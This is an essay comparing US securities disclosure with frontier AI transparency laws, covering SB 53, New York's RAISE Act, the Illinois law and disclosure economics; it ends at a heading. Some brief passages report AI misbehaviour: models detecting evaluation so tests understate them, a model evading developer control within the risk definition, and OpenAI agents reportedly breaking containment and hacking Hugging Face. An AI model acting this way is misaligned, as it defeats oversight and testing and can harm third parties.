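# Lessons from corporate disclosure failures for frontier AI transparency reporting

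## What companies and AI developers must disclose

Corporate disclosure is the publication, mostly required by law, of facts about a company that outsiders could not otherwise learn. Its modern US form dates from the 1930s, when Congress responded to the 1929 stock market crash by requiring companies that sell securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) to the public to publish their finances and main risks. Frontier AI transparency reporting began around 2023, when the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, started publishing documents that describe how they test those models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they apply. This reporting was voluntary at first. California has required parts of it since January 2026, New York and Illinois follow from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

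In both corporate disclosure and frontier AI reporting, the company writes the report and knows far more about the risk than the people who bear it. Securities regulators have about ninety years of experience with firms that filed every required form and still hid large losses or dangers, while AI regulators have almost no such experience. How much of the securities experience applies to AI depends on how similar the two systems are, including who reads the documents and who signs them.

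### US securities filings

Companies file disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, and the SEC puts them in a free public database. Companies make most of these disclosures on three forms.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The statement describes the business, the people who run it, how the company will use the money, and the risk factors, which are things that could harm the company or its investors. It also includes several years of audited accounts. SEC staff read the draft and send back questions, and the company cannot complete the sale until the SEC declares the statement effective. The SEC does not vouch for the investment or for the truth of what the company wrote.

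Once public, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K and shorter, unaudited reports in the quarters between. The 10-K includes updated risk factors and a discussion in which management must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect results. The company must also report certain events on Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days. These include the chief executive resigning, the company dismissing its auditor, and the company concluding that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts. Since December 2023, they have also included cyberattacks that the company judges material, which roughly means that they would matter to a reasonable investor.

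An independent accounting firm audits the financial statements in the 10-K. It tests them against Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, a common set of rules written by a private standards board and recognised by the SEC, and publishes a signed opinion. At larger companies it also gives an opinion on the internal controls that produce the numbers. The audit does not cover the risk factors or management's discussion, and the auditor does little more than read those parts for statements that conflict with the accounts. These unaudited parts most resemble an AI safety report, because they consist of prose, forecasts and judgments about what might go wrong.

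Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission anywhere in the registration statement, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors, underwriters and auditors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A broader SEC rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false and misleading statements in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, but the plaintiff must prove intent or recklessness. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify the periodic reports.

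### Model cards, safety frameworks and incident reports

Frontier developers produce three kinds of document, and two of the three have a rough counterpart among the securities forms.

A model card, which some firms call a system card, is a developer's published report on one model's tests, limits and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed the format in 2019 as a document of one or two pages, but a frontier developer's card can now run past a hundred. It is usually published on the day the model is released, which makes it the nearest thing to an S-1. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collected passages from the cards of early 2025. OpenAI rated a model "Medium" for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking and for autonomy. Anthropic wrote that its next model might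 well need the stricter safeguards that its own policy calls ASL-3. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. All three are serious warnings, but each company used a scale it had invented, so a reader cannot tell from the cards which model was the most dangerous.

Those scales come from the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in 2023. A framework centres on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. No securities filing is quite like a framework, which is partly a statement of method, like the accounting policies in the notes to a company's accounts, and partly a promise about future conduct.

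AI developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, as companies do with an 8-K, but under the American state laws these reports go to officials in confidence, not to the public. The laws require reports only for "critical safety incidents", a short list of severe events such as death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law to require these documents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

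The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, and so does the penalty clause, so a smaller frontier developer that skips a required report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

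The rest of SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere and lawful activities of the federal government. It also excludes losses in share value, the harm that securities law exists to prevent, because the act states that lost equity is not property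 damage.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, uses outside parties to assess risk, secures unreleased models against theft, and manages risks from its own internal use. The act does not specify a right answer on any of the ten. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier draft, observed that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for developers' plans and only required them to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risk. In the preamble to the act, the Legislature finds that the public needs reporting that is mandatory, standardised and objective, but the act standardises only the list of topics. The duty to comply gives the framework some force, because the Attorney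 General can seek a civil penalty if a developer breaks a promise it has published. The developer must review the framework at least yearly, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The second public document is a transparency report, due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, including the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. Model cards were already an industry custom, and one that contains all this information satisfies the requirement. Deployment means making a model available to third parties, so a model used only inside the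 company requires no transparency report, however capable it is. The law also has no public equivalent of the 10-K, so after release a developer need not publish anything further about a model unless it substantially modifies it.

SB 53 has a separate, confidential channel for reporting on developers' internal use of their models. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

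The last provision is the closest to securities law. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This puts SB 53 somewhere between the two securities standards described above. An honest and reasonable error is a defence, which it is not for a company that sells shares on a false registration statement. But because honesty alone is not enough, the Attorney General, who alone can sue, would not have to prove intent. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, but it does not require any company officer to sign anything.

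### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. She signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law applies from 1 January 2027. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion of lost equity, and the same two tiers, ten framework topics and ban on misleading statements.

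The two laws differ mostly in who administers them. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue. New York creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets that office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office must also agree to the developer's schedule for internal-use summaries. Incident reports are due within 72 hours in New York, against 15 days in California. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This may be a small change, but a regulator with rulemaking power could make it significant. As in company registration, New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them before they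 develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Privately held developers must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), this made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an annual independent audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses internal controls, and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's framework and disclosure provisions. The lead auditor signs the report, and within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit tests compliance,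 not whether the model is safe or the framework's thresholds are sensible. Illinois also requires machine-readable risk summaries so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois ownership-style disclosure statement and whistleblower duties take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028. The law's text sets no later date for the transparency report, the incident reports or the ban on misleading statements, so these would also take effect in 2027. Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. For the core documents, the statutes support the second view because most of the wording is identical.

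The European Union obtains similar documents through its AI Act, which puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. The duties are heavier where a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk. The main reader in Europe is therefore the regulator, whereas in California it is the public, and the state government does not routinely receive the full risk assessments. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to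 apply on 2 August 2025, and the act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that an approach built on published safety frameworks is gaining ground despite the political shift away from AI regulation.

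### The "trust but verify" reasoning

Before California turned to disclosure, its legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, that would have set safety standards directly. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, summed up its principles as "trust but verify".

The argument for trusting developers is that they have most of the technical expertise and nearly all of the data, while the science of testing AI models is immature. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early rules may be ineffective or unnecessary, but rules that wait for proof may come too late. If companies design and publish their own safeguards, governments can learn what works and legislate later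 with better evidence. The argument for verifying what developers disclose draws on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies had internal studies of climate risk that differed from their public position. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but a conflict of interest is reason enough for verification. Their report therefore recommended combining public disclosure with whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harms.

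State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presented SB 53 as an application of that approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The act includes the disclosure, incident reporting and employee protections. On third-party evaluation, it requires developers only to describe their approach and report how far outsiders took part, so on a plain reading, a developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes this gap in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

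Defenders of the law mostly reply that it was meant as a first step. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right place to begin with a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That seems a fair defence of the design, but it concedes most of the critics' factual point. Disclosure has been required by law since January 2026, while much of the verification must wait for New York's office in 2027 and the Illinois auditors in 2028.

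When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, California said the episode fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

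### Comparing the two systems

| | US securities filings | Frontier AI reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Investors, through a public database | The public, for model cards and frameworks; state officials in confidence, for incidents and internal use; the AI Office, for full reports under the EU Code |
| Agreed standards | A common accounting rulebook, plus SEC rules on the contents of each form | Lists of required topics; no common tests or thresholds |
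| Who checks | An independent auditor, for the accounts; SEC staff, at least once every three years; investors who sue | No routine check of published reports in California; a state office in New York from 2027; an outside auditor in Illinois from 2028; the AI Office in the EU |
| Who signs | The chief executive and chief financial officer, most of the board, and the audit firm | No executive, under any of the three state laws; the lead auditor, in Illinois |

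Some of these gaps are policy choices that a legislature could reverse next year, for example by requiring chief executives to sign model cards. Four other differences are more fundamental, and they limit what anyone can infer about AI reporting from the record of corporate disclosure.

AI has no agreed rules of measurement like the accounting principles that let an analyst compare two companies' revenue. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no common standards for measuring how far AI increases what a person can do, and they called the existing techniques "nascent and ad hoc". The Illinois auditor can therefore establish whether a developer kept to its own thresholds, which is useful, but has no outside standard for judging the thresholds themselves. A company's accounts do not change during an audit, but models can often detect that they are being evaluated, so a test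 may understate what they would do in use.

When an AI developer fails to disclose a risk, the harm falls on outsiders. A shareholder who loses money on a false filing chose to buy the shares, can sell them, and can sue. SB 53 covers risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, who may never have used the product, and none of the three state laws gives them a right to sue for a violation. Investors may even gain from a risk that harms other people. Securities disclosure assumes that well-informed buyers will discipline a company by paying less for its shares, and that assumption is weaker here. A rule based on what matters to investors can also miss the dangers that matter most to everyone else. If anything, this difference is a reason for stronger checks on AI developers than securities law imposes.

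Publishing a full account of how a model helped testers towards a biological weapon, or of a weakness in the defences around an unreleased model, could help an attacker, a risk that financial figures rarely carry. All three state laws therefore allow redactions to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security and trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is legitimate or merely convenient for the developer. Giving an auditor the unredacted text, as Illinois does, or reporting confidentially to a regulator partly solves this, but the public still has to rely on someone else's reading.

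Many developers have no public shareholders. A company that raises its money privately files no S-1 or 10-K, and it lacks the stock analysts and short sellers who have a financial reason to read a listed company's documents sceptically. Rule 10b-5 still covers what it tells its private investors, but the public doesn't see those conversations. The model card and the safety framework may be nearly all that the law makes such a developer publish about its risks. A developer inside a listed group, such as Google within Alphabet, is covered by the parent company's 10-K. But Alphabet writes its risk factors for its shareholders, and a grave danger to the public can be a small item in the accounts of a company that size.

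## Why firms withhold bad news

In 1981 two economists independently showed that, under certain conditions, every company except the worst would voluntarily publish what it knows. Securities law and the new AI laws are written on the opposite assumption, that companies will keep quiet about their problems unless compelled to disclose them. The conditions rarely hold in full, but each one that fails explains a particular kind of silence, so the argument is useful for working out what a disclosure law has to do.

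### The argument that disclosure needs no mandate

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. The seller can say nothing, or something vague, but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this and so states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

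Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors pay each company's expected quality. If no company publishes its quality, investors pay 50 for each, so every company above 50 would do better by publishing. Investors realise that the silent companies must all be below 50 and pay only 25 for them, so the companies between 25 and 50 publish too. The price of a silent company then falls to 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Jiang (2025) gives a compact proof in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides. Unravelling can stop only at a cut-off where a company's quality equals what investors pay for silent companies. If all companies below a cut-off T stay silent, their average quality is T/2, and T equals T/2 only when T is zero.

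The result depends on five premises:

- Companies cannot lie. They may say nothing, but whatever they publish is true, because the law or a warranty makes lying too expensive.
- Publishing costs nothing, and neither does checking what a company has published.
- Every company knows its own quality, and readers know that it knows.
- Readers assume the worst about a silent company.
- The readers' low opinion costs the company money.

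Grossman compared laws against lying with laws that require companies to disclose information. If his premises hold, a law against lying is enough, even when the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the customer again. SB 53 contains both kinds of law, and if those premises held for frontier AI, its publication requirements would add nothing.

He also considered claims that nobody can check easily. A doctor may know that he is the best in the world at treating ulcers but have no way to prove it to a patient. The seller can instead guarantee the outcome, as a lawyer does by charging much less for a lost case, and buyers will take a refusal to give a full guarantee as a bad sign. This would be hard to extend to catastrophic AI risk, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, leaving it unable to pay what it had guaranteed.

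### Costly disclosure and uninformed companies

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model differs only in adding a fixed cost of disclosure. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works through a simplified version. If the cost is 10 on the same scale from 0 to 100, a company at the cut-off T gets T − 10 by publishing and T/2 by staying silent. These are equal when T is 20, so companies below 20 say nothing, and investors value them at 10 each. A company of quality 19 would be left with 9 if it published, so it prefers silence, even though investors then value it well below its true quality. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes.

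The cost can be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the harm done when competitors read it. Smith cites research showing that companies often redact parts of the contracts they must file with the SEC. AI developers face both costs and also risk helping attackers. Developers with nothing terrible to hide therefore have good reason to leave things out, so readers can't treat every omission as a sign of bad news. Developers with something to hide benefit from this doubt. The model suggests that lowering the cost of disclosure works as well as punishing silence. If the cost falls from 10 to 2, the cut-off falls from 20 to 4. One way to lower the cost is to report in confidence to a regulator or auditor.

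*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information that wouldn't help competitors, such as a forecast of annual earnings. Its explanation is that investors can't be sure a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Investors therefore can't tell silent companies that know nothing, which are average, from those hiding bad news. They give both the same price, somewhere between what each group is worth, so companies with bad news are valued more highly than they would be if they disclosed it.

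To put numbers on this, let p be the share of companies with no information. Of the informed companies, those below T stay silent. The average quality of all silent companies is then

[50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

and a company exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, so this average has to equal T. Solving for T gives 100 × √p ÷ (1 + √p).

| Companies with no information | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding bad news |
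|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

Companies can withhold bad news because some silent companies have nothing to report, and investors can't tell which ones. In a simple model of this, the share of companies that stay silent is the square root of the share that have nothing to report. If one company in a hundred has nothing to report, one in ten stays silent.

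### Why a duty to disclose needs a duty to test

The obvious remedy is to require every company by law to test its product. If everyone knows about the requirement, "we have no information" stops being a plausible excuse. In the table, cutting the uninformed share from half to a tenth reduces the share of companies that stay silent from 71 percent to 32 percent. But the share hiding bad news rises slightly, from about 21 percent to about 22 percent, because some of the newly tested companies get bad results and hide them. Companies do gain less by hiding bad news, since investors now value a silent company at 24 instead of 41. Testing has to be nearly universal to get rid of most of the hiding.

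A duty to disclose without a duty to test may make things worse. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a mandate, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and hidden the result, so the seller does best to test and publish. When everyone obeys a mandate, silence means that the seller never tested, so buyers no longer suspect a hidden result and the seller can leave the product untested. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, similarly found that when enforcement is imperfect, making it stricter leaves companies less inclined to report selectively but also discourages them from looking for information.

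SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because the only duty to test comes from the safety framework that each developer writes for itself. A developer that never tests whether a model can copy itself onto outside servers, for example, has no result to summarise. Frontier developers do test a great deal, and most would want to know about such a danger for their own sake. But when a model card doesn't mention a capability, readers often can't tell whether the developer got a bad result, got a reassuring one it thought not worth reporting, or never tested for it.

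### How readers and managers behave

The models so far have assumed that readers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender holds private information and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't misstate it. A receiver then judges what the information is. The sender does better when the receiver's judgment is more favorable, and the receiver does better when it is more accurate. The models predict that all senders except those with the worst information will reveal it. Instead, senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected more credulous receivers withheld more, so withholding looks like a sensible response to a credulous audience.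 These results come from play without repeated feedback, but readers of reports about rare catastrophes lack such feedback too.

A small share of credulous readers can stop the unravelling. In the example with quality from 0 to 100, free disclosure and fully informed companies, suppose that a fifth of readers assume a silent company is average, at 50, while the rest reason correctly. If the price reflects the mix, the cut-off is about 17 instead of the zero that the theory predicts. If half of readers are credulous, it is 33.

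Evidence from real companies is less direct, because nobody can observe what managers know and don't say. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked for signs of withholding in share prices. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold back bad news until too much builds up, bad announcements should move share prices more than good ones, because they contain more that investors don't already know. They found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The asymmetry could have other explanations, such as investors reacting more strongly to bad news, so I would call this supportive evidence rather than proof.

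However, managers often volunteer bad news, and according to Smith, the models described above can't explain how often they do it. One likely reason is that shareholders sue companies that stay silent too long, so an early warning offers some protection. Another is that admitting bad news earns a manager a reputation for candour, which makes later good news more believable. Both reasons depend on an audience that can hurt the company, and this is where frontier AI differs most from the theory. Grossman's buyer pays less for the unlabelled box, but a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to pay less because the developer was vague about biological weapons. The developer would therefore lose little money by staying silent, even if the public assumed the worst.

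### Detection and penalties

If the market doesn't punish companies for withholding bad news, the law has to. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a company that cares only about money conceals a bad result whenever the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If the authorities catch one offender in three, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain to deter concealment.

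Economists estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches about a third of corporate frauds. They derived the estimate from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed companies in the United States. After Enron's accounts fell apart in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. If this scrutiny exposed every fraud those clients had already begun, then the share that ordinary scrutiny catches is the rate at which frauds came to light at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. The best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The true share is probably lower, because some frauds must have survived even the closer scrutiny.

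The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, and comparisons of their accounts from 1998 to 2000 suggest this was true. The method also counts allegations that ended in settlements, because courts almost never reach a verdict on intent. With those caveats, the estimate implies that about one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

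SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection is one in three, the expected penalty for concealing something is at most about $333,000 per violation. The smallest company that the act can fine has annual revenue of just over $500 million and takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. OpenAI, with 2025 revenue of around $13 billion according to press reports, takes in that much in about 40 minutes. If an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh that loss at the same chance of detection. That would take more than 150 violations at the maximum penalty. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so an Attorney General might argue that each misleading statement is a separate one, but it is hard to imagine a court finding that many in a single model card.

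The detection rate may also be lower for AI developers than for listed companies. Privately held developers have no short sellers looking for trouble, so detection depends more on insiders. However, outsiders can test a released model for themselves, whereas investors can't inspect a company's books. That doesn't help with a model that the developer uses only internally.

The best counterargument is that the fine hardly matters next to the loss of reputation. Listed American companies lose about 25 percent of their market value on average when a fraud is revealed. For a developer worth $100 billion, that would be a loss of $25 billion, or 25,000 times the maximum fine. In the extreme case, Andersen had already lost its clients by the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction for obstruction of justice.

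I think this argument is right about companies that deceive the people they do business with, but weaker for AI developers. Andersen's business depended on people trusting its word, so it had nothing left to sell once that trust was gone. An AI developer sells a capable model, which remains just as capable after a scandal about its safety report. Much of the 25 percent presumably reflects investors learning that the company was less profitable than they had thought, and a hidden danger to the public need not mean lower profits. Concern for reputation also discourages candour. Publishing an alarming result is certain to damage a developer's reputation, while burying it does so only if someone finds out. If the chance of exposure is one in three, being caught must do more than three times as much damage as disclosure before reputation favours honesty. It might, particularly for a company that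 presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful one, but no law should count on it.

### Whether mandated disclosure works at all

Larger fines and compulsory tests would produce more disclosure, but disclosure helps only if someone uses it. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails at this step. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view that most people find the large volume of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. For a mandate to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to state them clearly, and readers have to find, understand and act on them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this is usually too much to expect, and that lawmakers keep passing such mandates partly because they are cheap and look like action. If they are right,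 even a completely honest model card will do little good.

In an earlier study of 18 transparency policies, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil found, as Shen and colleagues report, that disclosure is frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. But they also found that it can work when the policy starts from what users need and is built to last. Los Angeles County, for example, makes restaurants display a letter grade for hygiene at the entrance. Diners see the grade while they are choosing where to eat, and restaurants know they do.

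Shen and colleagues apply this research to laws that make AI developers describe their training data, and identify three gaps. The laws often don't require the information needed to meet their stated goals, there are few ways to check what developers report, and the reports may not change what developers do or what the public understands. Checking is especially hard because outsiders usually can't work out from the finished model alone what data it was trained on. Safety reporting under SB 53 has the same gaps to some degree, especially the lack of routine checks.

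The general case against mandated disclosure is weaker for safety reports than for mortgage forms, though. Hardly any investors read a 10-K, but analysts do, and their trades move the price that everyone else pays. Model cards likewise need only a few hundred competent readers, and they already have them among researchers, journalists, officials and the safety teams of rival developers. But model cards have no equivalent of the share price, so a specialist's alarm may have no consequences for the developer. A regulator with the power to demand more tests could create consequences, as could a large customer or an insurer that refused to deal with a developer over a bad report. SB 53 creates none of these. Of the three state laws, New York's comes closest, because it sets up an office with rulemaking power.

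## Materiality: which risks must be reported

Any large company knows thousands of facts that might worry somebody, so a disclosure law needs a rule for which ones the company must report. Securities law uses materiality, the test of whether a fact is important enough that a company must disclose it or state it correctly. The company applies this test to its own bad news first, and often nobody else does, because outsiders rarely learn about the facts it judged unimportant.

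### The legal test

In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34 percent of TSC Industries, proposed to take over the rest, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's control of TSC and the value of the offer. The court of appeals ruled for Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low. It held that an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact need not be important enough to change the shareholder's vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned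 a third of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors. The Court therefore would not rule, without a trial, that the statement also had to tell them that National's executives chaired TSC's board and its executive committee.

Many important facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had denied three times that it was in merger talks and then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. It also endorsed an earlier judge's view that a merger in which a small company is bought out can become material sooner than a lesser deal,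 even though most early talks fail, because it means the company's "death".

Supporters of Basic's position also argued that early merger talks need secrecy. The Court answered that secrecy affects whether a company has a duty to speak, not whether the fact is important. Similarly, an AI developer may be justified in redacting a test result because it is dangerous, but the result is still important.

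A company can also stay silent about a material fact without committing fraud. Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3 percent. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5 percent limit for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41 percent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements. That part covers half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out, so an investor must point to something the company said. Buyers can still sue over required facts missing from a registration statement, and the SEC can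 enforce its own disclosure rules.

SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring developers to publish certain facts. But a developer that says nothing about a danger outside the required contents probably breaks no rule.

### Numerical thresholds

As a rule of thumb, accountants long treated an error below 5 percent of the relevant figure, such as net income, as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) says that a company that has overstated its income by 4 percent may not leave the error uncorrected just because it falls below that threshold. A percentage can serve as a first step, but a small error may still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, conceals an unlawful transaction, triggers a bonus for managers or affects compliance with a regulation. The bulletin gives the staff's view rather than a binding rule, and it covers only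 errors in financial statements.

In 2011, as the law firm Proskauer recounts in *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the Supreme Court also rejected a statistical cut-off. A drug manufacturer had argued that reports of harm from its product were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The ruling matters for AI because the first evidence of a dangerous behaviour may be a handful of odd test runs.

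Several of the SEC staff's factors also apply to model cards. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards when a model answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. A two-point error matters little if the true score is 20 percent, but if the true score is 61 percent, reporting 59 would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

Relying on judgment has a drawback, though, because the managers who decide whether an error is material are the ones who made it. Experts told an SEC advisory committee that the bulletin had worked well over its first 25 years, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). But accounting researchers who reviewed managers' materiality analyses found that in most cases the managers had called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5 percent of earnings. Managers often argued that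 earnings were unusually low that year. The researchers found between 17 and 26 percent of those claims suspect, and the SEC had challenged none of them.

A percentage rule works especially badly for rare disasters. Suppose a company has a yearly profit of $10 billion and a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion liability. The expected loss is $100 million, or 1 percent of profit. A manager who applied the 5 percent rule to expected losses would leave the risk out unless the chance of disaster reached 0.5 percent a year. Yet the event could bankrupt the company and harm people who own none of its shares. The reasoning in *Basic* about a company's "death" supports disclosure here, although the merger in that case was far more likely to happen than this disaster.

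### Citigroup's subprime disclosures

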